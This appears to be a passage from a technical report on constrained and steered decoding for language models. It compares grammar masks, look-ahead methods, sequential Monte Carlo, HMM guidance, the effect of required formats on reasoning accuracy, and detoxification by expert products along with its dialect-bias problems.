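A sampler needs fewer drafts if it can predict early which ones will end well, and a model can be trained to make this prediction by estimating the look-ahead value of an unfinished text. Sequential Monte Carlo can use this estimate, V̂, to score unfinished drafts. It multiplies each draft's weight by V̂(new)/V̂(old) at each step and replaces the estimate with the experts' real score at the end. Errors in V̂ then cancel, so the method remains exact in the limit, and a better estimate reduces the number of drafts needed. FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by its classifier's estimate and never corrects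 the errors, so it is a heuristic. Loula and colleagues chose hand-written experts instead because learned functions require extensive training for each problem.

Sampling under a grammar constraint can require very little training. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, start from the observation that a masking program already tracks the text's position in the grammar. Its parser records the structure so far, and its lexer records the word in progress. For example, after "(bv" in one of their grammars, the parser has recorded only the opening bracket, but the lexer has already narrowed the word to "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor".

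The method, SHIM, uses these two records and the candidate token to predict how likely the base model is to finish with a valid text. The predictor is trained on 1,000 texts that the base model generated without constraints, with every token labelled by whether the whole text was valid. Training takes at most five minutes. During decoding, SHIM multiplies the probability of each valid token by the prediction for that token.

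Özgü and colleagues compared SHIM with masking and with ASAp, an older method that records dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples. ASAp is exact in the limit, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that it can take thousands of samples to start converging. On 14 grammars for expressions over binary numbers, a simple logistic-regression version of SHIM gave these averages with Mistral-7B.

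| Method | KL divergence from the product | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was probably faster than masking because it avoided some of the long endings that masking can force on a text. It came closer to the product than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars and on three of four SQL queries.

SHIM is still a heuristic. It guarantees valid output, but its prediction ignores everything about the text that the grammar doesn't track, such as the subject matter, and no later step corrects its errors. The test compared probabilities only on valid texts that the base model had produced within 1,000 attempts. If the base model almost never produces text that fits a grammar, there are few valid texts to learn from or measure.

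### Revising a finished text

Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises one complete text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues begin with a text generated under a mask and then repeat two steps.

1. Cut the text at a random position and let the masked decoder write a new ending.
2. Replace the old text with the new one with probability

min(1, [base(new) · q(old | new)] / [base(old) · q(new | old)])

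where q(new | old) is the probability that step 1 turns the old text into the new one. If the replacement fails, keep the old text.

Z appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the cut is always at the beginning, the fraction is the new text's importance weight divided by the old one's. In the three-digit example, a proposed move from 010 to 100 is then accepted half the time, and the reverse move is always accepted. The probability of 100 falls from 0.5 to 0.375 after one round and to 0.344 after two. Every text along the way obeys the rule, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution gets steadily closer to the product, which it reaches only in the limit.

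They tried three ways of choosing the cut. After ten rounds on problems with binary numbers, the measured KL divergence was 2.1 times lower than with masking when they cut at random, 2.4 times lower when they cut more often where the model was uncertain, and 5.1 times lower when they always cut at the beginning. These ratios are only a rough guide because the measure includes an unknown constant.

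The same researchers also tested the method on fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. They generated 100 starting inputs with each method for SQLite and for an XML parser, then let a standard fuzzer modify them for an hour. With ten rounds and cuts at uncertain positions, the fuzzer exercised 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. For the XML parser, the figures were 12.8%, 10.7% and 11.1%. With only two rounds, coverage was close to masking's.

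All three versions achieved higher coverage than masking, but the closer a version came to the product, the lower its coverage. Fuzzing benefits from varied inputs, and cutting in the middle may have produced more useful variants than accurate sampling did. The differences were small, and the experiment covered one model and two programs.

### Backtracking

A decoder can also backtrack as soon as it reaches a dead end. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who needs the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. A language model gave 57% probability to the function `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking let the model begin with `matrix`, because other valid names start that way, but then blocked `rank`, so the model wrote `matrix_power` 58% of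 the time.

AdapTrack starts by treating every unexplored continuation as valid, and lowers its estimate of the look-ahead value whenever it finds an invalid one. For example, ruling out `matrix_rank` lowers the correct probability of starting with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder therefore keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks a different first token. The larger the correction, the more likely the decoder is to go back.

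Li and colleagues prove that the texts explored during decoding have the right probabilities relative to one another. But the method still treats unexplored texts as fully valid, so sampling a single text is only approximate. The approximation can improve if the program keeps its estimates from one text to the next.

To test the method, Li and colleagues collected 419 functions that version 2 of the TensorFlow library had moved to longer names. The models had to complete a call without being told the version, while the mask allowed only names valid in version 2. DeepSeek Coder found the right function 11% of the time with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. Three other models of similar size gained 35 to 40 percentage points. This test isolates the problem that backtracking solves, so gains should be smaller elsewhere. They were 11 to 14 points on 1,000 GitHub files that used such functions,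 and 0.6 to 5 points on general programming problems in TypeScript.

AdapTrack ran the language model about 20% more often than masking when the older names were valid, and about 60% more often when the newer names were valid. Limiting backtracking to two to eight tokens preserved most of the benefit, but the proof no longer applies with such a limit.

### Training a model to imitate the product

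Preference training can teach a model to imitate the product if the reward is the logarithm of the expert's score, because the product is then the optimum of training. The trained model needs no extra drafts, but the imitation is a heuristic. Training only approaches the optimum, and Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases no imitation can be both perfect and efficient.

A model that imitates the product imperfectly can still generate the proposals for importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. The weights then correct for its errors, and the method is again exact in the limit of infinitely many samples.

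### Products in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks, predict all of them at once, fill in some, and predict the rest again, so they don't have to write from left to right. Within one step, the prediction for each blank doesn't depend on what will fill the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows why masking invalid tokens at each position separately fails. If "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, a point is acceptable in either position, but filling both positions independently can produce "..".

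The same independence makes the product easy to compute within a step. If the rule is an automaton, a pass from the end of the text to the beginning computes the total probability of valid completions for every position and state. These look-ahead values can't feasibly be computed for an ordinary language model. A second pass uses them to draw a valid text, and the draw is exact for that step's prediction. However, the steps together don't sample exactly from the diffusion model's distribution over valid texts, a task Dang and Ermon consider intractable.

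On JSON requests to outside programs, the method raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the decoder picked the most likely tokens. When the decoder sampled at random, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, mainly because most of the unconstrained samples had been invalid. A straightforward version of the method more than doubled the running time. Repeatedly splitting the text into halves that a graphics processor can handle in parallel reduced the extra time to 4%.

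Automata become very large when distant parts of a text depend on each other. Suppose a form lists ten answers, each chosen from four letters, and must repeat them in the same order. An automaton needs a separate state for each of the 4¹⁰ possible lists, or about a million states. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, instead represent the rule as ten equalities, each with a table of 16 possible pairs. An automaton suits some rules better, such as a requirement that many numbers add up to a multiple of five, so their program can combine both forms.

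On nine tasks and three models, every output from Su and Zhang's method obeyed the rules, compared with 0 to 79% of unconstrained outputs, and the method took at most 7% more time. Outputs that obeyed the rules could still be wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, every output had the required form, but at most 1.4% reached the target number.

A product can also serve as an intermediate step between two models. Diffusion models generate text quickly because they fill in many tokens at once, but they are often less accurate than left-to-right models. In *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge*, Shi, Trippe and colleagues (2026) aim to generate text that follows a left-to-right model's distribution at a diffusion model's speed. Correcting the diffusion model's drafts directly fails because the two models' predictions differ too often. The method therefore first turns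 the drafts into samples from a token-level product of the two models, using a form of rejection sampling that replaces the first rejected token. It then picks one of four candidates using importance weights that favour the left-to-right model.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Dream-7B alone answered 72.0% correctly at 26 tokens per second, and the left-to-right model Qwen2.5 answered 95.5% correctly at 49 tokens per second. Together they reached 95.3% at 101 tokens per second. The match to Qwen's distribution is approximate because there are only four candidates, and the weights also leave out some constants for simplicity.

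The gain depends on the exponents given to the two models. In a programming test with one candidate, giving the diffusion model an exponent of 0.3 and Qwen 0.7 raised the speed from 57 to 85 tokens per second, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.7%. With exponents of 0.9 for the diffusion model and 0.1 for Qwen, the speed reached 168 tokens per second, but accuracy dropped to 30.5%.

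## Are hard constraints reliably met, and at what cost to the output?

Suppose a user asks for today's weather in New York, and the model must reply with a JSON request to a weather service. The request is valid if it parses and fits the service's format, and correct if it also has the right function and city. A request for the weather in Paris would be valid but wrong. Constrained decoding may also change the base model's relative probabilities among valid requests, which the sequence-level product preserves.

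Meeting a hard constraint doesn't guarantee the right distribution or correct answers. Masking usually produces valid text in the wrong proportions, and even perfect sampling from the product gives wrong answers if the base model assigns them higher probability than correct ones. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores whether the values in an output are accurate as well as whether the output follows a format.

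### How masked text can still be invalid

A mask allows a token if at least one valid text, however long, continues from it. But every decoder stops at some token limit. Dang and colleagues point out that a model can keep opening braces, which the mask allows, and reach the limit before closing any.

The test used 1,000 requests for function calls, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a limit of 128 tokens. With masking and four drafts, 95.3% of the JSON calls were valid, and 16 drafts raised this only to 95.4%. For calls in a Python-like notation, 98.1% were valid with four drafts and 99.2% with 16.

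Masking also fails when the program that builds the mask doesn't fully support the rule. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 JSON schemas, mostly from real software, for *JSONSchemaBench* and generated one output for each schema they tested. The table gives the percentage of schemas for which the output complied. The OpenAI result comes from OpenAI's own model, and the others come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

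| Program | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 |

OpenAI scored low because it rejected many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the hard ones, but its output complied with all of those. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second time limit. On an official test suite covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features, XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but let invalid text through in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and let invalid text through in one. The benchmark appeared under the Guidance project's GitHub account, and the programs have changed since early 2025, so the size of the gaps matters more than the ranking.

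### Looking ahead within the token limit

Dang and colleagues' remedy is a mask that accounts for the number of tokens left. Suppose the output must be `{"x":`, then one or more digits, then `}`. The opening `{"x":`, each digit and the closing brace are one token each, and the limit is five tokens. The method works backwards from the finished text to find the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state.

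| Text so far | Fewest tokens still needed |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3 |
| `{"x":` | 2 |
| `{"x":` and at least one digit | 1 |
| the complete object | 0 |

The decoder allows a token only if the output can still be validly completed within the remaining tokens. With one token left after `{"x":482`, the mask allows only `}`, because another digit would leave no room for the closing brace. Every finished output is therefore valid, but a model that would have written 48217 writes 482 instead.

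The actual program stores the automaton as matrices, so a graphics processor can compute the mask for the whole vocabulary at once. It also accepts nondeterministic automata, which can follow several possible states simultaneously and are often much smaller. For example, a function might take the arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ and require at least one complete pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). A deterministic automaton has to keep track of every unmatched argument so far, so its size grows exponentially with n, while a nondeterministic one follows each pair separately and grows linearly. For the SQL grammar in the experiments, the nondeterministic automaton had about 32,000 states, and trying to build the deterministic one exhausted the available memory.

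### Multiplying the automaton with a hidden Markov model

The improved mask still treats likely and unlikely endings alike. In the earlier example of three binary digits, it would produce 100 half the time. Correcting this requires the look-ahead value, which is far easier to compute for a hidden Markov model than for a modern language model. Developers can therefore train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and use the hidden Markov model's look-ahead values instead.

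*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced this approach as GeLaTo, which used a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states, trained on text sampled from GPT-2 Large, to make the language model include given keywords in a sentence. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced its successor, Ctrl-G, which extended the method to any rule that a deterministic automaton can express. A 7-billion-parameter model guided by a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such rules.

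*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that guidance by a hidden Markov model met constraints more reliably than FUDGE, a classifier that only estimates the look-ahead value. On CommonGen, a test of writing sentences from keywords, the hidden Markov model included all the required words in 100% of cases, because its estimate is exactly zero when no valid ending remains. FUDGE did so in 47.0% of cases, NADO, which also trains a neural network to steer, in 88.8%, and a search method called A*esque in 98.8%. The hidden Markov model's sentences also overlapped more with human-written ones than FUDGE's did (BLEU scores of 0.290 and 0.246), so the guarantee did not visibly worsen the output here. The paper's own method also reached 100% and had a BLEU score of 0.321.

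Dang and colleagues multiply the hidden Markov model by the automaton. The product is another hidden Markov model, whose states pair a hidden state with a step through the automaton. For each candidate token v after the text s, it gives a probability that assumes the finished text obeys the rule. The decoder then draws from

q(v | s) ∝ base(v | s)^w · hmm(v | s, rule)^(1−w)

This is a token-level product whose strengths sum to one, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects its errors.

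Sampling two million training texts took about two hours on one graphics processor, and training took up to three more hours. The next table shows each method's running time relative to unconstrained generation and its percentage of correct SQL queries on 500 questions from the Spider benchmark.

| Method | Running time | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.08 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
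| Look-ahead mask | 1.10 | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| With hidden Markov model | 3.11 to 10.2 | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With one draft, looking ahead lowers accuracy, since there are no other drafts to correct a bad proposal. With eight drafts, it raises accuracy by about two points, or roughly ten questions out of 500. Nearly all of that gain comes from the look-ahead mask, which adds almost no computation. The hidden Markov model adds only 0.1 points and roughly triples the running time, though it helps more with four drafts.

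On the function calls, both look-ahead methods produced valid JSON every time. But even with 16 drafts and the largest hidden Markov model, only 71.6% of the calls were correct, compared with 69.7% for masking. A better constraint on the format therefore could not prevent most of the remaining errors.

### Do required formats make models reason worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that output formats themselves cause some errors. They compared answers given in free text, in a format requested by the prompt, and in JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure JSON output. Free text usually did best on reasoning tasks, such as school arithmetic or joining the last letters of several names. On classification tasks, JSON mode was often as good as free text or better, perhaps because it limits the possible answers.

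Some of the damage had simple causes. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave its answer before its reasoning. On the arithmetic task, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with a JSON schema, but 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse. For GPT-4o-mini, a mode that enforced an exact schema beat the looser JSON mode by 5 to 10 points on all three reasoning tasks, although Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more harm.

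In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured-generation company .txt, Kurt objected that the comparison used different prompts. One prompt for the last-letter task told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the tests on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) with clearer prompts, and masking raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on arithmetic, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed Kurt's finding for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 92.7% of the shuffled-object problems in free text and 65.9% with an enforced schema. On the other two tasks, the schema made little difference.

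Using Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1, Geng and colleagues found that masking never lowered accuracy on the three tasks and raised it by up to 3.7 points. They also describe how a mask could cause an error. If a model would otherwise write "89,000" where only digits are valid, the mask blocks the comma, and the model might write "890000" instead of "89000".

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the same prompts with and without masking to separate the effect of the format instruction from that of the mask. Six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters averaged 61.5% accuracy on mathematics, science and logic when answering in free text. Asking for a format lowered accuracy to 57.3%, and adding the mask lowered it further to 55.7%. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant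 loss or gain, 36 already showed it without the mask.

In the product of experts, the instruction changes the base model's distribution, and the mask is the expert that multiplies it. Lee and colleagues excluded masking without any mention of the format because it produced incoherent text.

Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format removed most of the loss. Compared with answering in the format directly, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in two. The second step roughly doubles the number of tokens. A hidden reasoning phase before the formatted answer also helped, but it made results worse in 11 combinations.

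Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But masking badly hurt GPT-5.4 nano in formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON. Its predecessor handled the same XML prompt without this problem, so the fault seems specific to GPT-5.4 nano, but it shows that masking alone can do serious harm.

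Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard competition mathematics when the instruction asked for JSON with many fields. No mask enforced the format.

| Output | Token limit | Answers cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Most of the loss came from the token limit, which explains much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who allowed 8,192 tokens and asked for only two fields. The limit doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, since none of its answers were cut off and a longer limit barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME competition problems, a difference of seven questions that could be due to chance.

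Simpler formats lowered accuracy far less. Haiku scored 90.3% when the JSON had a single field for reasoning, which was no worse than free text. But GPT-4o scored only 17% when it had to give only the answer, compared with 56% in free text. A single score for a commercial model may also be unreliable. When Fan repeated one test of Sonnet, accuracy fell from 93% to between 60% and 63%, probably because the provider had changed something.

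The 2024 claim therefore holds for some models and tasks, but the mask is usually not the main cause of the loss. A format does the most harm when it leaves the model too little room to reason before it answers. Applying the mask only to the final answer avoids much of this harm.

### Training the model under the grammar

Masking can also produce a wrong answer when the grammar excludes the model's preferred wording. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose preferred next word is "great" or "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. The model picks "real" instead and ends up with "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed the right answer, "major success".

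GrammarRL trains the model to avoid such traps, without needing any correct answers to learn from.

1. For each input, the model generates three outputs under the mask. A beam search adds a fourth.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output in two ways, without the mask: how probable the output is given the input, and how probable the input is given the output.
3. Training makes outputs that beat the others in their group more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

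The two scores are average log probabilities, so adding them amounts to multiplying two experts. The first expert alone can favour bland outputs with little information about the input, while the second favours outputs that preserve the input's content. Training on either score alone sometimes left the model worse than before.

The table gives results for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks are translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. Scores run from 0 to 100. The first and last columns use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely valid token at each step.

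| Task | Masking | Masking, beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 34.2 / 62.8 / 61.1 | 39.0 / 66.3 / 63.2 | 57.0 / 68.6 / 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 38.4 / 44.2 / 47.8 | 38.5 / 45.7 / 51.2 | 39.4 / 49.2 / 56.0 |
| Names | 43.5 / 68.1 / 75.2 | 59.0 / 81.9 / 85.7 | 57.8 / 81.2 / 78.7 |

The average gain over masking is 9.8 points, with no extra computation per text after training. Beam search on the untrained model is still better at finding names, and every new grammar requires new training. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it's unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

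GrammarRL changes the base model's relative probabilities to get more correct answers. On the glosses, this worked much better than extra sampling. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model scored lower with sequential Monte Carlo, ten drafts and hand-written content checks (23.6) than with plain masking.

### What a guarantee can cover

A decoder can guarantee a requirement if a program can determine, for any unfinished text, whether a valid ending still fits within the token limit. Such requirements include data format syntax, a list of permitted function names, a maximum length, required keywords, banned words and exact quotations from a given document.

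Some requirements can be checked only after the model has written all or much of the text. For example, a program can run finished code on a set of tests and discard any that fails, so users see only code that passes. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will produce passing code within a given number of attempts, or that passing code is correct in cases the tests don't cover.

Hard constraints can't guarantee truth, tone or harmlessness because no program can decide them reliably, even for a finished text. A schema can require the location in a weather request to be a real city, but it can't determine which city the user meant. An exact quotation can appear in a sentence that misrepresents its source. A mask can ban every word on a list of insults, but the model can still write something cruel in polite language or give dangerous instructions in valid JSON.

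## Do soft experts control attributes without harming fluency?

A soft expert, such as a toxicity classifier or a pair of small language models, can make an attribute much more or less common while keeping the text readable. In the best-known experiment, steering GPT-2 cut the share of prompts that led to toxic text from about a half to an eighth. But fluency falls as the steering gets stronger, and an expert may also suppress harmless text that resembles its examples of unwanted text. Few tests cover instruction-tuned models, which most people use today.

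### Measuring control and fluency

To measure toxicity, most researchers use Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text from 0 to 1. They count scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) cites a figure of 88% for how often this threshold agrees with human raters. The service changes over time, so scores from different years are not comparable.

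The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which depends on how well another, usually larger, language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 25 means that this model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is meant to indicate better fluency, but repetitive text can also score low because it is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge the fluency of texts from 48 combinations of model and control method, and found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. One model's repetitions of "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" had low perplexity, while an elegant sentence about the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer had high perplexity.

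The ratio of distinct words to total words did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. But repetition was a common failure in these tests, and the measure could miss subtler damage. Other studies count distinct sequences of one, two or three words across several continuations of the same prompt. This reveals a model that keeps writing the same thing, but random words would also score well. Human raters can judge fluency directly, but usually only for a few hundred short passages.

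Perplexities from different studies are not comparable either. GeDi, which builds a classifier from a small language model, had a perplexity of 60.0 in the 2021 tests described next and 38.2 on non-toxic prompts in *PG-CE* (2025). In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, which used harder prompts and a much lower sampling temperature, its perplexity was 7.5.

### Detoxifying GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large. DExperts multiplies the base model's probabilities by the ratio of an expert's probabilities to an anti-expert's. For each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens with each method. The second column below gives the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the third gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

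| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
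| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The non-toxic expert alone was more toxic and less fluent than the full product, probably because it had learned to write online comments. In the product, the anti-expert cancels most of that style. Removing the separate expert raised perplexity to 52.0 and reduced diversity.

The comparison with GeDi is harder to interpret because GeDi ran with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words that tends to raise perplexity. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because DExperts had a toxicity of 0.307 and a perplexity of 32.5 with experts the same size as GeDi's. Larger experts mainly improved fluency. Even the smallest experts, with 124 million parameters, reduced toxicity to 0.302, but perplexity rose to 38.2.

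The method also needed little data. After three minutes of training on about 650 comments each, an expert and an anti-expert together reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Steering a small version of GPT-3 lowered its average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

Scoring each prompt by the worst of its 25 continuations makes the problem and the improvement look larger than they would to someone reading a single reply. If all prompts were equally risky, the fall from 52.0% to 12.8% would correspond to one from 2.9% to 0.5% per continuation. In the human evaluation, raters compared single continuations for 120 prompts. They chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose GPT-2, and judged the two equally fluent. The continuations were 20 tokens long, which is too short to show whether a steered model would stay coherent over a page.

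### Changing the sentiment of a prompt

Liu and colleagues also steered sentiment with experts trained on film reviews. They used 5,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, and 2,500 negative prompts, which it always continued negatively. The table shows the percentage of positive continuations when each method steered towards positive text.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
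|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 50.0 | 0 | 29.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

DExperts worked very well on neutral prompts, but nearly two-thirds of its continuations of negative prompts stayed negative. A product can only reweight tokens to which the base model gives some probability, and DExperts removes the base model's unlikely tokens before applying the experts. After a bleak opening, few cheerful words may remain. The positive expert alone did better on negative prompts because it was not constrained by the base model, but it tended to turn every text towards films.

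Steering in the other direction was easier. With 2,500 positive prompts, DExperts made 64% of the continuations negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is generally easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse.

The classifier that scored these results was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, so it may have given high scores to text that sounded like a review but that ordinary readers would not call positive. Human raters, who provide a useful check on the classifier, found that when DExperts steered positive prompts towards negative text, it achieved the intended sentiment better in 62% to 78% of comparisons with GPT-2 and three other methods. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was less on topic and much less fluent.

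### The price of more strength

A short calculation shows why weak steering is cheap and strong steering is expensive. Take the product p(x) ∝ base(x) · f(x)^α, and let s be the average of log f(x) over texts drawn from it. As the strength α increases,

ds/dα = Var(log f)

dKL/dα = α · Var(log f)

where Var is the variance under the current product and KL is the product's divergence from the base model. Dividing the second line by the first gives α. Each further unit of the expert's average log score therefore costs α units of divergence. The first gains are almost free, and at a strength of 3 a small gain costs three times as much as at a strength of 1.

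In the politeness example from the start of the report, raising the strength from 0 to 1 improved the expert's average log score by 0.23 and increased divergence from the base model by 0.09. Raising it from 1 to 3 improved the score by only another 0.10 and increased divergence by another 0.17. Text that differs greatly from what the base model usually produces is more likely to be awkward, though higher divergence doesn't always mean worse writing.

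Saglam and Kalogerias's results follow the same pattern. They steered GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with three completions per prompt. One of the methods they tested, RAD, uses a reward model as the expert, and β sets the expert's strength.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
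| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 |

The first step lowers toxicity by 0.38 and adds 1.4 to perplexity. The last lowers toxicity by only 0.025 and adds almost 1.0.

DExperts barely changed the output here, despite its success in 2021. The prompts were harder, but the sampling temperature of 0.1 may matter more. It puts nearly all the probability on the top token, and because DExperts discards unlikely tokens before applying its experts, they may have almost no alternatives to reweight. The nearly unchanged perplexity fits this explanation. Default settings from one study can fail in another, so a fair comparison would vary the strength of each method. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), for example, reports lower average toxicity than DExperts at comparable perplexity, using a language model that plans its text with a diffusion process.

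Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between control and fluency for both toxicity and sentiment. They chose a strength of 3.2 for sentiment because beyond roughly that point, further losses of fluency brought smaller gains in control.

Fluency scores also don't measure whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In a small rewriting experiment, the system received a review that praised a restaurant's food but complained of horrible staff and very rude workers. At a strength of 2, it returned "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent but omits the complaint.

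### What the detoxification audits found

A classifier used as an expert can score well by steering text away from harmless content. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that basic methods easily improved the standard automatic scores on RealToxicityPrompts, which Liu and colleagues also used for their prompts. But the detoxified models became worse at modelling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as highly toxic, so lowering the score further may mostly remove harmless text.

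*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces much of this damage to the training data. In toxicity datasets, the "toxic" label often coincides with African American English or with mentions of minority identities. A classifier learns this correlation, and steering then pushes the model away from both the dialect and the mentions. In the paper's tests, generated text deteriorated when prompts were in African American English, so people who write in that dialect would have to switch to another to get good results.

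A high strength magnifies such a bias. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless remark a 95% chance of being non-toxic in standard English, but only 60% in African American English. At strength 1, the expert favours the standard version by a factor of 1.6. At strength 10, the factor is about 100. GeDi averages the evidence over the length of the text, then applies an exponent, with a recommended value of 30.

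The problem remains when a pair of language models replaces the classifier. DExperts' anti-expert was trained on comments that annotators had marked as toxic, so it can learn the same coincidental patterns. An expert made from a prompt needs no labels, but it inherits whatever the base model associates with words such as "toxic". A JSON syntax mask avoids this kind of error because its rule is exact.

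The choice of toxicity classifier for evaluation can hide the damage. The DExperts results were scored with Perspective, a service from Jigsaw, which also published the comments used to train the experts, so the classifier and the experts may share blind spots. Because toxicity classifiers have known biases, Liu and colleagues added human ratings. Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, relies on Perspective more directly, using it to adjust the numerical representation of the prompt. Perspective then flagged toxic text for only 0.3% of prompts. They repeated the evaluation with a second classifier, Detoxify, and TIDE still did better than the alternatives at comparable perplexity. A second classifier helps guard against overfitting to the first, but it may have learned the same bias against a dialect.

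### Adding more experts

The calculation for a single expert also gives a rough estimate of how far several combined would diverge from the base model. At low strengths, the divergence is about half the variance of the sum of the experts' weighted log scores. The variances of unrelated experts add up, so three equally influential ones produce about three times the divergence of one, while three copies of the same expert produce nine times the divergence. Real attributes such as "polite" and "formal" fall somewhere in between.

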